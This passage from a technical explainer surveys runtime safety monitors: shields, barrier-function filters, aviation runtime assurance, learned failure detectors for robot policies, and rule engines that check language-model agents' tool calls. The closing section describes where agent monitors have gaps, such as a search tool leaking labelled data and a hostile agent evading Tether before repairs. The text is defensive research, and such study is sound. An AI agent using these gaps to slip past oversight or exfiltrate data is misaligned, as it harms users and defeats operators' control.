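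The ModelPlex formula also links this approach to the proofs in the first section. A verifier can search in advance for any state in which the network's action would violate the formula. If there is none, the network can run without a monitor. Teuber and colleagues used this method to transfer a safety proof to a network. The search covers every state before deployment, but it works only for networks that the verifier can handle. A monitor works with a network of any size because it checks one state at a time.

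### Shields computed in advance

For the car, a person found the rule and proved it. A computer can derive such a rule if the system has a manageable number of states. The result is called a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with a water tank.

The tank holds 100 litres. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second, and when the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. A policy learns when to open the valve so as to save heating energy. The shield comes from a calculation that treats the environment as an opponent:

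1. List every combination of water level, valve setting and time since the last change.
2. Mark the combinations that violate a requirement.
3. Mark any combination in which every permitted valve setting could lead to a marked one, for some possible inflow and outflow.
4. Repeat step 3 until there is nothing left to mark.

The shield then allows only actions that cannot lead to a marked combination. For the tank, the calculation covers 602 states, and one result is that the valve must not open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, the valve could let in 6 litres before it is allowed to close again, which would fill the tank. A monitor that checked only one second ahead would still let the valve open at 94 litres.

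Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield blocks actions only when necessary, given its model of the environment. The shield can run before the policy and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or run after the policy and replace unsafe choices. The second arrangement can also protect a finished policy that nobody can change.

Computing the shields took 2 seconds or less for the tank, two small grid worlds and a simulated car. An unshielded car was still crashing into walls at the end of its training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. The shield has to stay in place after training, though, because a policy that has always had its mistakes corrected may never learn to avoid them.

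The environment model in this calculation can be crude, as long as it includes everything that might happen. If the inflow pipe delivered 3 litres per second, the tank could overflow despite the shield. The calculation counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the shield, because a shield cannot be designed to handle events that the model excludes.

The number of states limits the method. With only 20 values for each of a quadrotor's twelve state variables, the list in step 1 would have about 4 × 10¹⁵ entries. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shielding mainly on small problems with discrete states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits a problem into parts and computes their shields in parallel, which helps when the parts interact little.

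### Which requirements a monitor can enforce

Monitors can enforce safety properties but not, in general, liveness properties. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider showed in 1985 that every requirement on a run is a combination of the two. In 2000, Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties. No finite run violates a liveness property, so there is never a point at which such a monitor should stop the program for violating one.

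The braking monitor would therefore accept a network that never drives the car out of the car park. Whoever deploys the car has to check separately, usually by testing, whether it reaches its destination.

A monitor that can replace actions can enforce more than one that can only stop the system. If the office robot from the first section has a deadline for visiting the break room, a monitor could enforce it by taking over while there is still time to get there. But then the fallback has to be able to find its way through the building. The more of the task a monitor has to guarantee, the more of it the fallback has to be able to do, and the harder the fallback is to prove correct.

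A monitor also can't enforce every safety property. For example, no braking rule can ensure that no other car ever hits this one from behind. The shield calculation would mark even the starting state as unsafe.

### Allowing a small risk

A shield that tolerates no risk can bring a system to a standstill. For example, a robot on a slippery floor might slide into a pit from almost anywhere, so the shield would block nearly every action. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) instead compares each action's risk with that of the safest action available. An action's risk is the chance of ever reaching a bad state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can. The shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the lowest possible risk, where δ is a setting between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5,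 an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest.

Jansen and colleagues keep the calculation small by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety. In the arcade game Pac-Man, survival depends on the ghosts' positions but not on which dots Pac-Man has already eaten. The reduced models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones.

However, this shield does not keep the total risk below any particular limit. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example that fits a robot on a delivery round. The last stretch of the round carries an unavoidable 10% risk of a crash. Before it come two optional shortcuts, each with a 10% risk of its own. Taking one shortcut brings the total to 19%, and taking both brings it to

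1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

With δ = 0.5, the shield allows both shortcuts. At each one, the risk is 19% if the robot behaves as safely as possible afterwards, which is less than twice the minimum of 10%. If the limit is 20%, the second shortcut is acceptable only when the robot has skipped the first. A shield that uses only the robot's present position cannot apply this condition, because it has no record of whether the robot took the first shortcut.

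Giving the shield a memory helps, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on risk and leave every acceptable policy alone. Suppose chance sends a robot left or right with equal probability, each side has a safe route and a fatal one, and the limit on the risk is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal route only on the left meets this limit, and so does one that takes it only on the right. A shield that never interferes with an acceptable policy has to allow both. But then it also allows a policy that takes the fatal route on both sides and always crashes, because a single run covers only one side and doesn't show what the policy would have done on the other.

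Heck and colleagues give up the second aim. Their shield starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through the actions the policy has tried to take and permits each one if the worst possible total risk stays within the limit. The table gives results for two simulated tasks, using a policy trained without regard to safety. Each cell shows the resulting risk, followed by the share of the policy's choices that the shield allowed.

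| Task | Risk without a shield | Limit | Zero-risk shield | Shield that compares actions | Shield by Heck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 10% | 0%, 2% allowed | 0%, 2% allowed | 10%, 20% allowed |
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 20% | 0%, 2% allowed | 12.5%, 74% allowed | 12.5%, 94% allowed |
| Battery management | 47.9% | 5% | 0%, 77% allowed | 47.9%, all allowed | 4.7%, 84% allowed |

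In the corridor with a 20% limit, the policy was acceptable without a shield, yet the zero-risk shield blocked 98% of its choices. In the battery task, the shield that compares actions, using the difference between two risks rather than their ratio, allowed every action and exceeded the limit almost tenfold. The new shield stayed within the limit every time and could process at least 700 queries per second. The largest model tested had about 87,000 states.

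All these guarantees hold only if the probabilities are correct. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the probabilities from experience and updates the shield as data comes in. But the agent can learn how risky an action is only if something or someone tries it, and a cautious shield prevents that.

### Filters that adjust the action

Switching between a network and full braking makes the ride rough. A barrier-function filter intervenes more gradually, changing the proposed action by the smallest amount that keeps the system in the safe region defined by a barrier function. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the approach with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

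*Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) formulates the filter as a small optimisation problem solved at every moment. The filter picks the action u closest to the policy's proposal among those that satisfy dB/dt ≥ −αB, the condition from the section on behaviour over time.

For the car, B can be the margin m = d − v²/(2b). If the car accelerates at u, the margin changes at the rate −v − vu/b. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

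u ≤ −b + αbm/v.

So the filter caps the network's acceleration. With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the cap starts to have an effect at a gap of 68 m, where it is 2 m/s². At 60 m it is zero, so the car may no longer speed up. At 50 m the car has to brake at 2.5 m/s², and at 40 m, where no margin is left, at the full 5 m/s². The ride is smoother than with the switching rule, but the filter intervenes 25 m earlier. A larger α delays the intervention; at α = 10, the cap starts to have an effect at 42.8 m, as with the switching rule. The condition also has to hold at every instant, so a filter that runs only ten times a second needs extra margin.

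A poorly chosen barrier function can demand more braking than the brakes can deliver. If an engineer instead requires a gap of at least one second's travel, the barrier function is B = d − v, with d in metres and v in metres per second. At 20 m/s with a gap of 20 m, the condition then demands braking at 20 m/s², four times the brakes' limit, so the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that show in advance where such conflicts can arise in systems with linear dynamics. The margin m avoids the problem because it accounts for the strength of the brakes.

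A filter can also leave a robot stuck. Suppose the robot's goal lies directly behind a round pillar. The policy pushes it straight ahead, the filter removes the part of the motion that points at the pillar, and the robot stops. The safety guarantee still holds because the robot never hits the pillar. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that such resting points can be stable, which means that the robot returns to them after a small push. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) notes that a filtered system may instead go round in circles or drift away without limit, even if the unfiltered controller would reach its goal from any starting point.

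Filters tolerate small errors in the model fairly well. If an unmodelled disturbance reduces B at a rate of at most w, and the motors can still meet the condition, then B falls no lower than −w/α. An engineer who knows w can move the boundary outwards by that amount. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies such disturbances in general. This tolerance would not have helped on the wet road, because the brakes were already at their limit.

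### Aircraft and aviation rules

Aviation engineers call the Simplex pattern runtime assurance. Its best-known success is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that the US Air Force has installed in F-16 fighters since 2014, which overrides a human pilot rather than a neural network. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If the pilot is about to run out of room to recover, it rolls the aircraft level, pulls up at about 5 g and then returns control. Its developers credit it with saving more than ten pilots, several of whom had passed out during hard turns.

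The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. This order makes sense because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system therefore waits until the last moment to act, which it can do because engineers know very precisely how an F-16 pulls up.

In 2023, the US military research agency DARPA and the Air Force let learned agents fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, and DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. The tests show that a learned policy can fly such an aircraft under supervision, but they are weak evidence about automatic monitors because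 the final safeguard was human.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) used neural networks to keep simulated groups of F-16s from colliding. Even the fallback was too complex to prove safe, so at each step the monitor checked a complete plan that ended in a safe state. If a new plan failed the check, the aircraft continued with the last plan that had passed. The networks sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the combined system provably prevented collisions.

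ASTM F3269, a standard from ASTM International, covers the approach. It describes how to bound the behaviour of an aircraft function that is too complex for the usual certification methods. The first version, from 2017, applied to unmanned aircraft. The 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general and put the term "run-time assurance" in its title.

Rules for the learned components themselves are less settled. *GURU* cites 2024 and 2026 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and a 2024 roadmap from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The roadmap describes how the FAA intends to develop its approach and sets no binding requirements. *GURU* lists a joint process standard from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE as still in development. These documents and the draft standard place a learned component inside a development process with independent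 verification. A monitor can reduce how much depends on the component, but the applicant still has to show that the monitor, the fallback and the sensors are good enough.

### When there is no safe fallback

Many systems have no action that is safe in every state. A car can usually stop, and an F-16 with enough height can pull up, but a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over. A surgical robot that lets go of a blood vessel may do more harm than one that carries on. A small drone can land safely almost anywhere except over a crowd.

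Even stopping can be unsafe. A car that stops in a tunnel or on a motorway to avoid an obstacle may be hit from behind. The braking proof doesn't cover this risk, because its model contains only one car and one obstacle.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then began to pull over, a standard fallback manoeuvre, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally sensible after a crash, but the car had not detected that she was underneath it.

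## Detecting failures when no exact rule can be written

The braking monitor needs only the gap, the speed and a formula that separates safe combinations from unsafe ones. When a robot folds cloth, the cloth can slip out of one gripper or bunch up between the two, and nobody knows how to write a formula that detects these failures from camera pixels. Researchers instead build failure detectors, runtime monitors that learn from recorded runs. At each step, a detector computes a score that should rise when the run is going wrong, and it raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

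### What a detector can measure

One sign of a possible failure is an unfamiliar input. FAIL-Detect (Xu et al., 2025) learns which observations are common in successful runs and gives rare ones a high score. It needs no recorded failures, which are slow and sometimes expensive to collect. But a new tablecloth could raise the score of a good run, and a failed run could score low, because a gripper that closes just beside a cup may look much like one that closes on it.

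Another signal is disagreement between the policy's successive plans. Many robot policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first part and then plan again. They also choose partly at random, so a monitor can sample many plans from the same camera image. Sentinel, a 2024 system by Christopher Agia and colleagues, compares the plans sampled now with those sampled a moment earlier, over the period both cover. If the arm was about to pass a box on the left and is now about to pass it on the right, something is probably wrong.

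This check, called STAC, misses a policy that consistently does the wrong thing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) therefore uses it only to detect erratic failures. To detect other failures, its system, Sentinel, uses a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images) to check whether the robot is making progress on its task. Neither check needs recorded failures. Agia tested Sentinel on simulated tasks such as closing a box and covering an object, and on a real robot that pushes in a chair.

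A detector can also use the policy's activations, the intermediate numbers that its network computes to choose an action. SAFE, by Qiao Gu and colleagues (2025), trains a small network to predict failure from the activations in both successful and failed runs. People usually record only whether a run failed, not when, so SAFE labels every step of a failed run as a failure, even if the robot did everything right for the first half.

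Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, avoid this by requiring only that the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful one, wherever in the run each occurs. During training, they also find the sharpest rise in each failed run's score and push the average score after it above the average before it. Another AI model, GPT-5.2, estimated from video when each failure began, and the sharpest rise came, on average, within 2% of the run's length of that moment.

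The lightest of these detectors computes a single weighted sum of the activations. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) fits this sum to successful runs so that it estimates how much of the task remains. If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, half the task should remain after 10 seconds. A run with an estimate of 80% at that point is 30 percentage points behind, and that lag is its score. Failures that don't slow the robot down, such as spilling a few coffee beans while pouring, are harder to detect this way.

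All these detectors judge the present state or the policy's current plan. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also predicts what the planned actions will lead to. One network estimates from the camera images how much the scene resembles a failure. A second predicts how the first would represent the scene after up to ten planned actions, and scores that prediction. Either network can raise the alarm. When Liu and colleagues gave the second network actions from a different run of the same task, its accuracy fell from 76% to 67%, so it uses the actions and not just the image.

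Detectors vary widely in how long they take to run. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the policy took 67 milliseconds to plan, and repeated sampling for STAC raised this to 224 milliseconds. ReAP's image network took 10 milliseconds. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured 0.03 milliseconds for their weighted sum, on different hardware. A vision-language model that Park and colleagues used as a judge took 2.3 seconds per step and was less accurate than their own detector, at 71% against 84%.

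### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more successful runs. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing a threshold that keeps false alarms below a target rate. Suppose a team has 50 successful runs that it did not use for training, and it will accept false alarms in 5% of successful runs. The team records the detector's highest score in each run, sorts the 50 scores, and uses the 49th smallest as the threshold.

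The reason is a counting argument. Add one more successful run from the same conditions. Its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two. The probability of that is 2/51, or 3.9%. If the threshold were the 48th value, the probability would be 3/51, or 5.9%, which is over the target. In general, with n runs and a target α, the position is

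(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 18 or fewer runs and a 5% target, this position is past the end of the list, so there are too few runs to set a threshold.

The 3.9% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 50 runs the team might have collected. For the one set it has, there is a 28% chance that the true rate is above 5% and about a 3% chance that it is above 10%.

The guarantee holds no matter how the detector works. Conformal prediction of this kind limits false alarms on successful runs but provides no information about missed failures. For example, a detector that outputs random numbers would have the same guarantee and would catch about 4% of failures.

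Scores also tend to change over a normal run, for instance when the gripper first touches an object, so many detectors use a threshold that varies with time. Setting a separate 5% limit for each moment causes too many false alarms, because each run has many chances to cross a limit. With 20 independent moments, 64% of successful runs would raise an alarm. The usual remedy is to find each run's largest rise above the average curve, relative to the normal variation at that moment, and rank the runs by that number.

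Liu and colleagues point out that ReAP's thresholds have no strict guarantee. They use an approximate version of the ranking, and because either network can trigger an alarm, two limits of 5% could add up to 10%. They also had little data from real robots. For stacking plates, they had 20 successful runs for calibration, and the method that worked best in their simulations would use only about 14 of them for the ranking, too few to guarantee the 5% limit.

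### Detection, false alarms and warning time

Liu and colleagues ran several detectors on the same recordings of two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0, attempting the ten simulated household tasks in LIBERO-10. The recordings covered 150 test runs of each model, of which 75 failed for OpenVLA and 60 for π0. A vision-language model estimated when each failure began.

The table shows averages over five false-alarm targets between 5% and 25%. The false-alarm rates were calculated from the published detection counts and balanced accuracies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that raise an alarm and the share of successes that don't, so random guessing scores about 50%. The last column gives the timing as a share of the run's length, for only the failures that each detector caught.

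| Policy | Detector | Failures detected | False alarms | Average first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | FAIL-Detect | 30% | 24% | 7.4% late |
| OpenVLA | SAFE | 49% | 12% | 5.0% late |
| OpenVLA | ReAP | 81% | 27% | 8.1% early |
| π0 | STAC (half of Sentinel) | 94% | 78% | 7.6% early |
| π0 | FAIL-Detect | 84% | 12% | 9.7% late |
| π0 | SAFE | 84% | 11% | 1.9% late |
| π0 | ReAP | 78% | 5% | 4.5% early |

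STAC's high detection rate means little, because it also raised an alarm in most successful runs. FAIL-Detect did well on π0 but barely distinguished OpenVLA's failures from its successes. On π0, ReAP gave early warnings with few false alarms, though it caught slightly fewer failures than SAFE. It interrupted more than a quarter of the successful runs on OpenVLA.

ReAP's developers ran this comparison themselves, and results from different teams don't agree well. The ReAP team reports a balanced accuracy of 69% for SAFE on OpenVLA, while Park and colleagues report 82% for the same detector, policy and set of tasks. Small choices can account for such gaps. When Liu and colleagues trained SAFE with a different kind of label, its accuracy rose to 80%, but its alarms came near the end of the run. Ranking ReAP against Hide-and-Seek would therefore be unwise, though Hide-and-Seek's developers report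 85% for OpenVLA, 89% for π0 and alarms 4% to 8% of a run early on familiar tasks.

Bhardwaj and colleagues instead measure the share of failures caught at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a detector. They ran π0.5, a later model in the same family as π0, on six simulated tasks from the VLABench benchmark. Their detector caught 64% of the failures by the end of the run, but only 19% by the halfway point. Two versions of SAFE, which, unlike their detector, were trained on failures, caught 72% and 77% by the end.

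### Tasks that the detector has not seen

A general-purpose robot will meet tasks for which nobody has recorded runs. Park and colleagues trained each detector on seven of ten simulated tasks and tested it on the other three. They report balanced accuracy averaged over false-alarm targets of 15% to 25%, though most users would want lower targets.

| Detector | π0, familiar tasks | π0, unseen tasks | π0.5, familiar tasks | π0.5, unseen tasks |
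|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 61.9% | 49.0% | 61.5% | 59.1% |
| FAIL-Detect | 78.6% | 68.1% | 61.8% | 67.4% |
| SAFE | 87.0% | 80.1% | 78.8% | 64.1% |
| Hide-and-Seek | 88.5% | 89.2% | 85.6% | 71.3% |

With π0, Hide-and-Seek did no worse on unseen tasks than on familiar ones, but with π0.5 it did 14 percentage points worse, so a detector that transfers to new tasks with one policy may not do so with another. On a real xArm 6 robot, it was 91% accurate on unseen cube-handling tasks and 97% accurate on unseen tasks with kitchen objects, but these tasks were closely related to the familiar ones. The kitchen set consisted of putting a toy duck in a bowl, putting a carrot in a bowl, putting both in the bowl, and putting the carrot in the bowl and the bowl on a plate.

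ReAP reached 68% on three tasks it had not been trained on, compared with 77% when it was trained on all ten, even though Liu and colleagues used successful runs of those three tasks to set its thresholds.

Bhardwaj and colleagues instead report how often a detector gives a random failed run a higher score than a random successful one. Their own detector reached 91% on familiar simulated tasks and 90% on unseen ones, while FAIL-Detect fell from 90% to 63%. Their results on a real Franka arm are harder to interpret. For pouring coffee beans, a similar measure that compares single moments was 26%, well below chance, when the detector had trained on that task, and 84% when it had not. Each task had only 20 test runs, so luck may explain part of this result.

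New tasks also weaken the conformal guarantee, which assumes that the new run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption holds only approximately when the thresholds come from other tasks. A robot moved to a kitchen with different lighting might raise an alarm in half of its good runs, and the guarantee would not rule this out.

### Why most alarms can be false

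About half of the runs in these tests were failures, while a policy that someone has decided to deploy should fail much less often. Suppose it fails in 1% of runs, and the detector catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. Those figures are better than almost any in this section. In 10,000 runs:

- 100 runs fail, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- 9,900 runs succeed, and the detector raises an alarm in 495 of them.

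Of the 590 alarms, 95 (16%) are real. If half of the runs failed, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Improving a policy therefore makes each alarm less likely to be real, unless the detector also improves.

If 1% of runs fail, the team would have to cut false alarms to just under 1% of successful runs for half of the alarms to be real. By the ranking rule, a guarantee at the 1% level requires at least 99 successful calibration runs. A higher threshold would also miss more failures.

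Whether 16% is acceptable depends on how long each alarm takes to check and how serious the failure would be. If a person needs one minute to look at the camera image and press "continue", the team spends about six minutes for each failure caught. That is worthwhile if the failure would have damaged a machine, but not if it would have left a sock on the floor. People who see five false alarms for every real one may also start to press "continue" without looking, which this calculation doesn't include.

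### What happens after an alarm

In the real-robot tests of ReAP, the computer recorded each alarm but did not stop the robot. This let Liu and colleagues compare detectors on identical runs, but it can't show how many failures an alarm would have prevented, which depends on how much time is left and whether the robot has a better action available.

ReAP's average lead on OpenVLA was 8.1% of the run, or 2.4 seconds in a 30-second run. A program can stop an arm in that time, but a person in another room can hardly look up and understand the scene. A late alarm can still help if the mistake is reversible, such as a cube left on the table, but not if a glass is already falling. Even a perfect alarm would not help a walking robot that has no safe way to stop.

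*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses a failure detector to trigger recovery. The detector is a vision-language model trained first on 25 hours of robot recordings and then on a small set of labelled runs. From the camera images and the task instruction, it estimates the current phase of the task, whether something has failed, and whether the task is complete. When it detects a failure, the control software starts a recovery routine that engineers wrote in advance.

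They tried this on a real two-armed robot that picks up reels, passes them from one arm to the other and packs them into a box. In 40 trials, the detector caught 15 of 18 failures. The robot recovered from 13 of those 15 and completed 35 trials. In a simulated tool-sorting task, the detector caught 11 of 12 failures, and the robot recovered from all 11 and completed 39 of 40 trials.

No false alarm triggered a recovery in either task, but after 40 trials without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. The detection rate of 15 out of 18 is compatible with a true rate from about 59% to 96%. Ajith and colleagues trained the detector on labelled runs of both tasks and did not test it on unseen tasks.

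A failure score can help choose actions as well as trigger alarms. Park and colleagues had π0 propose several action sequences at each step and carried out the one with the lowest score. This raised the success rate from 83.4% to 87.4%. The method needs no separate recovery routine, but it can only choose among actions the policy proposes.

### When the policy and the detector fail together

If 1% of runs fail and the detector misses 5% of failures, one run in 2,000 fails without an alarm. This assumes that future failures resemble those on which someone measured the 5%. Suppose instead that a fifth of the failures come from scenes that are new to both the policy and the detector, and that the detector misses half of these. Its overall miss rate is then

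0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%,

and one run in about 700 fails without an alarm. In a new building, where most failures might be of this kind, the figure could approach one in 200.

Detectors that use the policy's activations are especially vulnerable to this. If the policy misidentifies a white plate as a white bowl and puts the carrot on it, its activations may look just like those of a successful run, and the estimate of remaining work will fall as it would in one. ReAP processes the images with a separate network, so it is partly independent of the policy, but a smudge on the lens affects both. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs should help most in this situation, yet FAIL-Detect did poorly on several of the unseen tasks above.

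The tests on unseen tasks do not measure shared failures well. Park et al. and Bhardwaj et al. withheld some tasks from the detector, but the policies had learned all of them. Measuring shared failures would require collecting runs in scenes that are new to both the policy and the detector, for example with different rooms, objects and camera positions, and counting the failures that raised no alarm.

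### How this differs from a proven override

The braking monitor comes with a theorem that the car can stop whenever the monitor's test passes, for every gap and speed in its model and whatever the network does. One counterexample would refute it. A failure detector is expected to miss some failures, so a single miss doesn't refute any claim about it. Its detection rate is an estimate from a few dozen recorded failures. The conformal guarantee covers only false alarms, and not the missed failures that can cause harm.

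The estimate is also tied to a particular policy. Retraining can change what the activations mean, so a team would have to refit and recalibrate any detector that uses them. Detectors that use images are less sensitive to a change of policy. Liu and colleagues trained ReAP on OpenVLA's runs and tested it on π0. Its balanced accuracy was 82%, compared with 87% when it was trained on π0's runs.

A detector therefore can't replace the monitor in the Simplex argument, because one that catches 95% of failures leaves the policy in control during the other 5%. But no proven rule can detect that a cloth has slipped. A laundry robot could use both. A proven rule would limit how fast its arms move near people, even if the detector missed every failure, and the detector would call for help when the robot mishandled a shirt.

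## Checking the actions of language-model agents

A proven rule can limit how fast a laundry robot's arms move because sensors measure their speed. Checkable rules are easier to write for an agent that works on a computer, which is a language model that calls tools. Tools are programs that read a file, send a message or run a command. Each call has a name and arguments, such as send(address, message), so a program can check the address without knowing why the model chose it.

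The model is a learned policy whose observations are the task and the results of earlier tool calls, and whose action is the next call. Verification tools have difficulty with even tiny transformers, so nobody can prove much about the model itself. Researchers instead prove properties of a layer between the model and its tools. This layer needs a written set of rules and an engine that checks each proposed call against the rules and the history of earlier calls. A proof can show that the engine applies any set of rules correctly, or that a particular set has the consequences its author intended. Security engineers also call the rules a policy, but this section calls them a "rule set" to avoid confusion with the learned policy.

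This is the Simplex design again, and the fallback is usually to refuse the call. Refusal is often harmless, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable.

### A rule with two states

Suppose a company wants its office assistant to obey the rule "no message to an outside address after a confidential file has been read". The engine only has to record whether the agent has read such a file, so two states are enough. It starts in the state "clean".

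| State | Proposed call | Decision | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Read a confidential file | Allow | Exposed |
| Clean | Send a message outside | Allow | Clean |
| Exposed | Send a message outside | Refuse | Exposed |
| Either | Anything else | Allow | Unchanged |

The company has marked salaries.xlsx as confidential but not menu.txt. The engine permits every call in this run:

1. Read menu.txt.
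2. Send a lunch order to an outside caterer.
3. Read salaries.xlsx. The state changes to "exposed".
4. Send the salary total to the finance department, an inside address.

In a second run, it refuses the last call:

1. Read salaries.xlsx. The state changes to "exposed".
2. Read menu.txt.
3. Send the lunch order to the caterer.

The lunch order is the same in both runs and contains no salary information. The engine blocks it in the second run because the rule depends on the sequence of calls, not on the message's content.

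Reading a confidential file puts the engine in the exposed state, and no row of the table returns it to the clean state. In the exposed state the engine blocks every outside message, so no such message can follow a confidential read. This is a safety property, the kind that a monitor can enforce, and the proof holds for runs of any length and for any model.

The weak point is the label "confidential". Suppose the company later adds a search tool that returns passages from any document. The agent searches for "average pay" and receives a paragraph from salaries.xlsx. The agent has made no call to read a confidential file, so the engine stays in the clean state and allows a message that quotes the paragraph to an outside address. The proof is still correct, but it covers only labelled reads and misses confidential information that reaches the agent another way. The engine could treat every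 unlabelled source as confidential, but then searching for the caterer's phone number would stop the agent from sending the lunch order.

### Rules that users write

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives users a small language for writing rules that restrict an agent's actions. Each rule names a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. If he is not, the agent has to ask the user for confirmation. Other responses are to stop, to carry out a set action, or to have the language model re-examine its own plan, which returns the decision to the component that the rule was meant to restrict.

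In Wang and colleagues' tests, their rules stopped unsafe code in over 90% of cases, prevented every hazardous action in ten categories of simulated household tasks, and kept self-driving cars within the law in every scenario. Checking the rules took milliseconds. These results are not proofs, and they depend on correctly computing conditions such as "is a family member".

Writing the rules takes work, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. In the household tasks, about 96% of the actions o1's rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. The o1 rules prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

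### What Tether proves and what it only tests

A rule about messages is hard to apply when the agent can run any program, because the command that starts a script doesn't show which files the script will open. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that deals with this by first running each command in a disposable copy of the file system. The software records the command's requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. From this record it infers a list of simple actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload that one". If the rules permit all of them, the software makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

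The engine also keeps a label for every file, which makes it more precise than the two-state rule. In the main example, an agent may upload a status report to an outside site but must not upload a sensitive inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and tries to upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but the copy has changed the report's label to "sensitive", so the engine refuses the second. The engine would also carry the label through any number of intermediate files. The agent can still upload files that are not sensitive.

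Inferring the actions involves guesswork. If a script reads one file and then writes another, the software treats the second as containing data from the first, even if the script wrote only today's date. This cautious rule causes some false alarms.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the engine in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks proofs. Only part of the system has such a proof:

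| Part of the system | Evidence |
|---|---|
| How rules combine, for example that adding a permissive rule cannot cancel a refusal | Proof checked in Lean |
| Seven guarantees about one set of 24 rules | Proof checked in Lean |
| Inferring actions from the record of a command | Tests with generated workflows and hostile agents |
| The operating system, the recording software and the network filter | Assumed to work |

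Two of the seven guarantees are that data labelled "secret" never leaves the local machine, and that an agent that has seen sensitive or untrusted data cannot gain administrator rights. The guarantees hold for permitted runs of any length. A language model helped find the proofs, which is safe because Lean rejects incorrect proofs regardless of their source.

The tests of the inference step found bugs. In an experiment with ten tasks, a hostile agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts at first and in none after two rounds of repairs. Ten tasks are too few to show that no gaps remain. A gap would matter because the guarantees apply to the inferred actions. If the software misses a copy, for example, the engine will have the wrong label for the file.

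Sistla and colleagues then replayed recorded runs from two collections of programming and system-administration tasks. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent in which a second language model reviews commands.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, standard settings | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's rules | 89.2% | 3.5% |

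The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs in which Tether can model every action, whereas a language model can also judge other runs. Sistla and colleagues also improved their rules by trying them on runs from the benchmarks, so Tether may do worse on new tasks. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 were for unrequested edits to protected files, and a user might have wanted to know about some of those. Another 17 were for commands that opened secret files without necessarily using their contents, such as a search through a whole disk.

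They give no figure for the overhead. The recording software they used slowed the experiments considerably, and they suggest replacing it with something faster.

### Proving that new permissions stay within a limit

An agent that works for hours may need access that nobody foresaw, and someone has to decide on each request. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, introduces a way to check such changes with Z3, an SMT solver. It forms part of OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents in isolated environments. The operator sets an outer boundary, and the solver looks for an action x such that

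the new permissions allow x, and the boundary forbids x.

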